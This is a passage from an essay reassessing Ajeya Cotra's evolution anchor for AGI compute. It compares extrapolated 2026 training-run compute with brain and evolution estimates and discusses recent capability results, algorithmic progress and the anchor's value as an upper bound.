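When Cotra wrote, the most advanced language model was GPT-3, which took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put growth in the computing used for the largest training runs at about 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate for six and a half years gives about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the end of 2026. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but that hardly matters on the scale of the anchor.

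| Quantity | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| A human brain from birth to age 32, according to Cotra | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Largest training run at the end of 2026, extrapolated | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Cotra's middle estimates for training a network somewhat larger than a brain | 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> |
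| Shulman and Bostrom's range, recalculated | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

The largest training runs now use a few hundred times as much computing as a human brain does while growing up, but only as much as Cotra's worms do in about 40 seconds. If training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about 26 years. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as useful every year, but these algorithms are for training neural networks and wouldn't necessarily reduce the computing needed to simulate worms.

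AI has nevertheless advanced a great deal using this tiny fraction of the anchor. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These results show that, once human writing is available to learn from, a good deal of what people use their intelligence for takes at least 14 orders of magnitude less computing than the anchor. They don't establish human-level generality, because most of the tasks are software tasks with checkable answers.

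The success of neural networks at writing and programming is more direct evidence about the difficulty of AGI than anything in the evolutionary record, partly because it avoids the selection effect. People would still exist if neural networks had never learned to write or program, so nothing guaranteed that we would see them succeed. We therefore don't need to multiply the computing estimate by 1/*p* to account for planets where intelligence failed to evolve and left no one to observe the failure.

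In the discussion of Erdil's question, one commenter argued for discarding the evolution anchor because it had failed so badly to predict the success of neural networks. Erdil answered that the anchor was only meant as an upper bound, and that a decade of progress was not strong evidence against AGI needing around 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. Erdil was right that successes using much less computing can't refute an upper bound. But AI has improved so much since then, using such a small fraction of that computing, that AGI now looks unlikely to need anywhere near 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP.

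The anchor had little influence on Cotra's forecast, which gave it a weight of 10%. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which Alexander thinks is no longer plausible. The main reason is that she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that learns tasks lasting hours or days, would barely change the result.

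The evolutionary estimate is still useful to people who doubt that neural networks will ever reach human-level generality, because it describes a second route to AGI that doesn't depend on today's methods and has worked at least once. Sempere, for example, found it persuasive that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, and so thought it worth pointing out that the estimate omits the computing needed to simulate the environment. Relying on this route means assuming that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky, and crows and octopuses support that assumption only up to their own level of intelligence.
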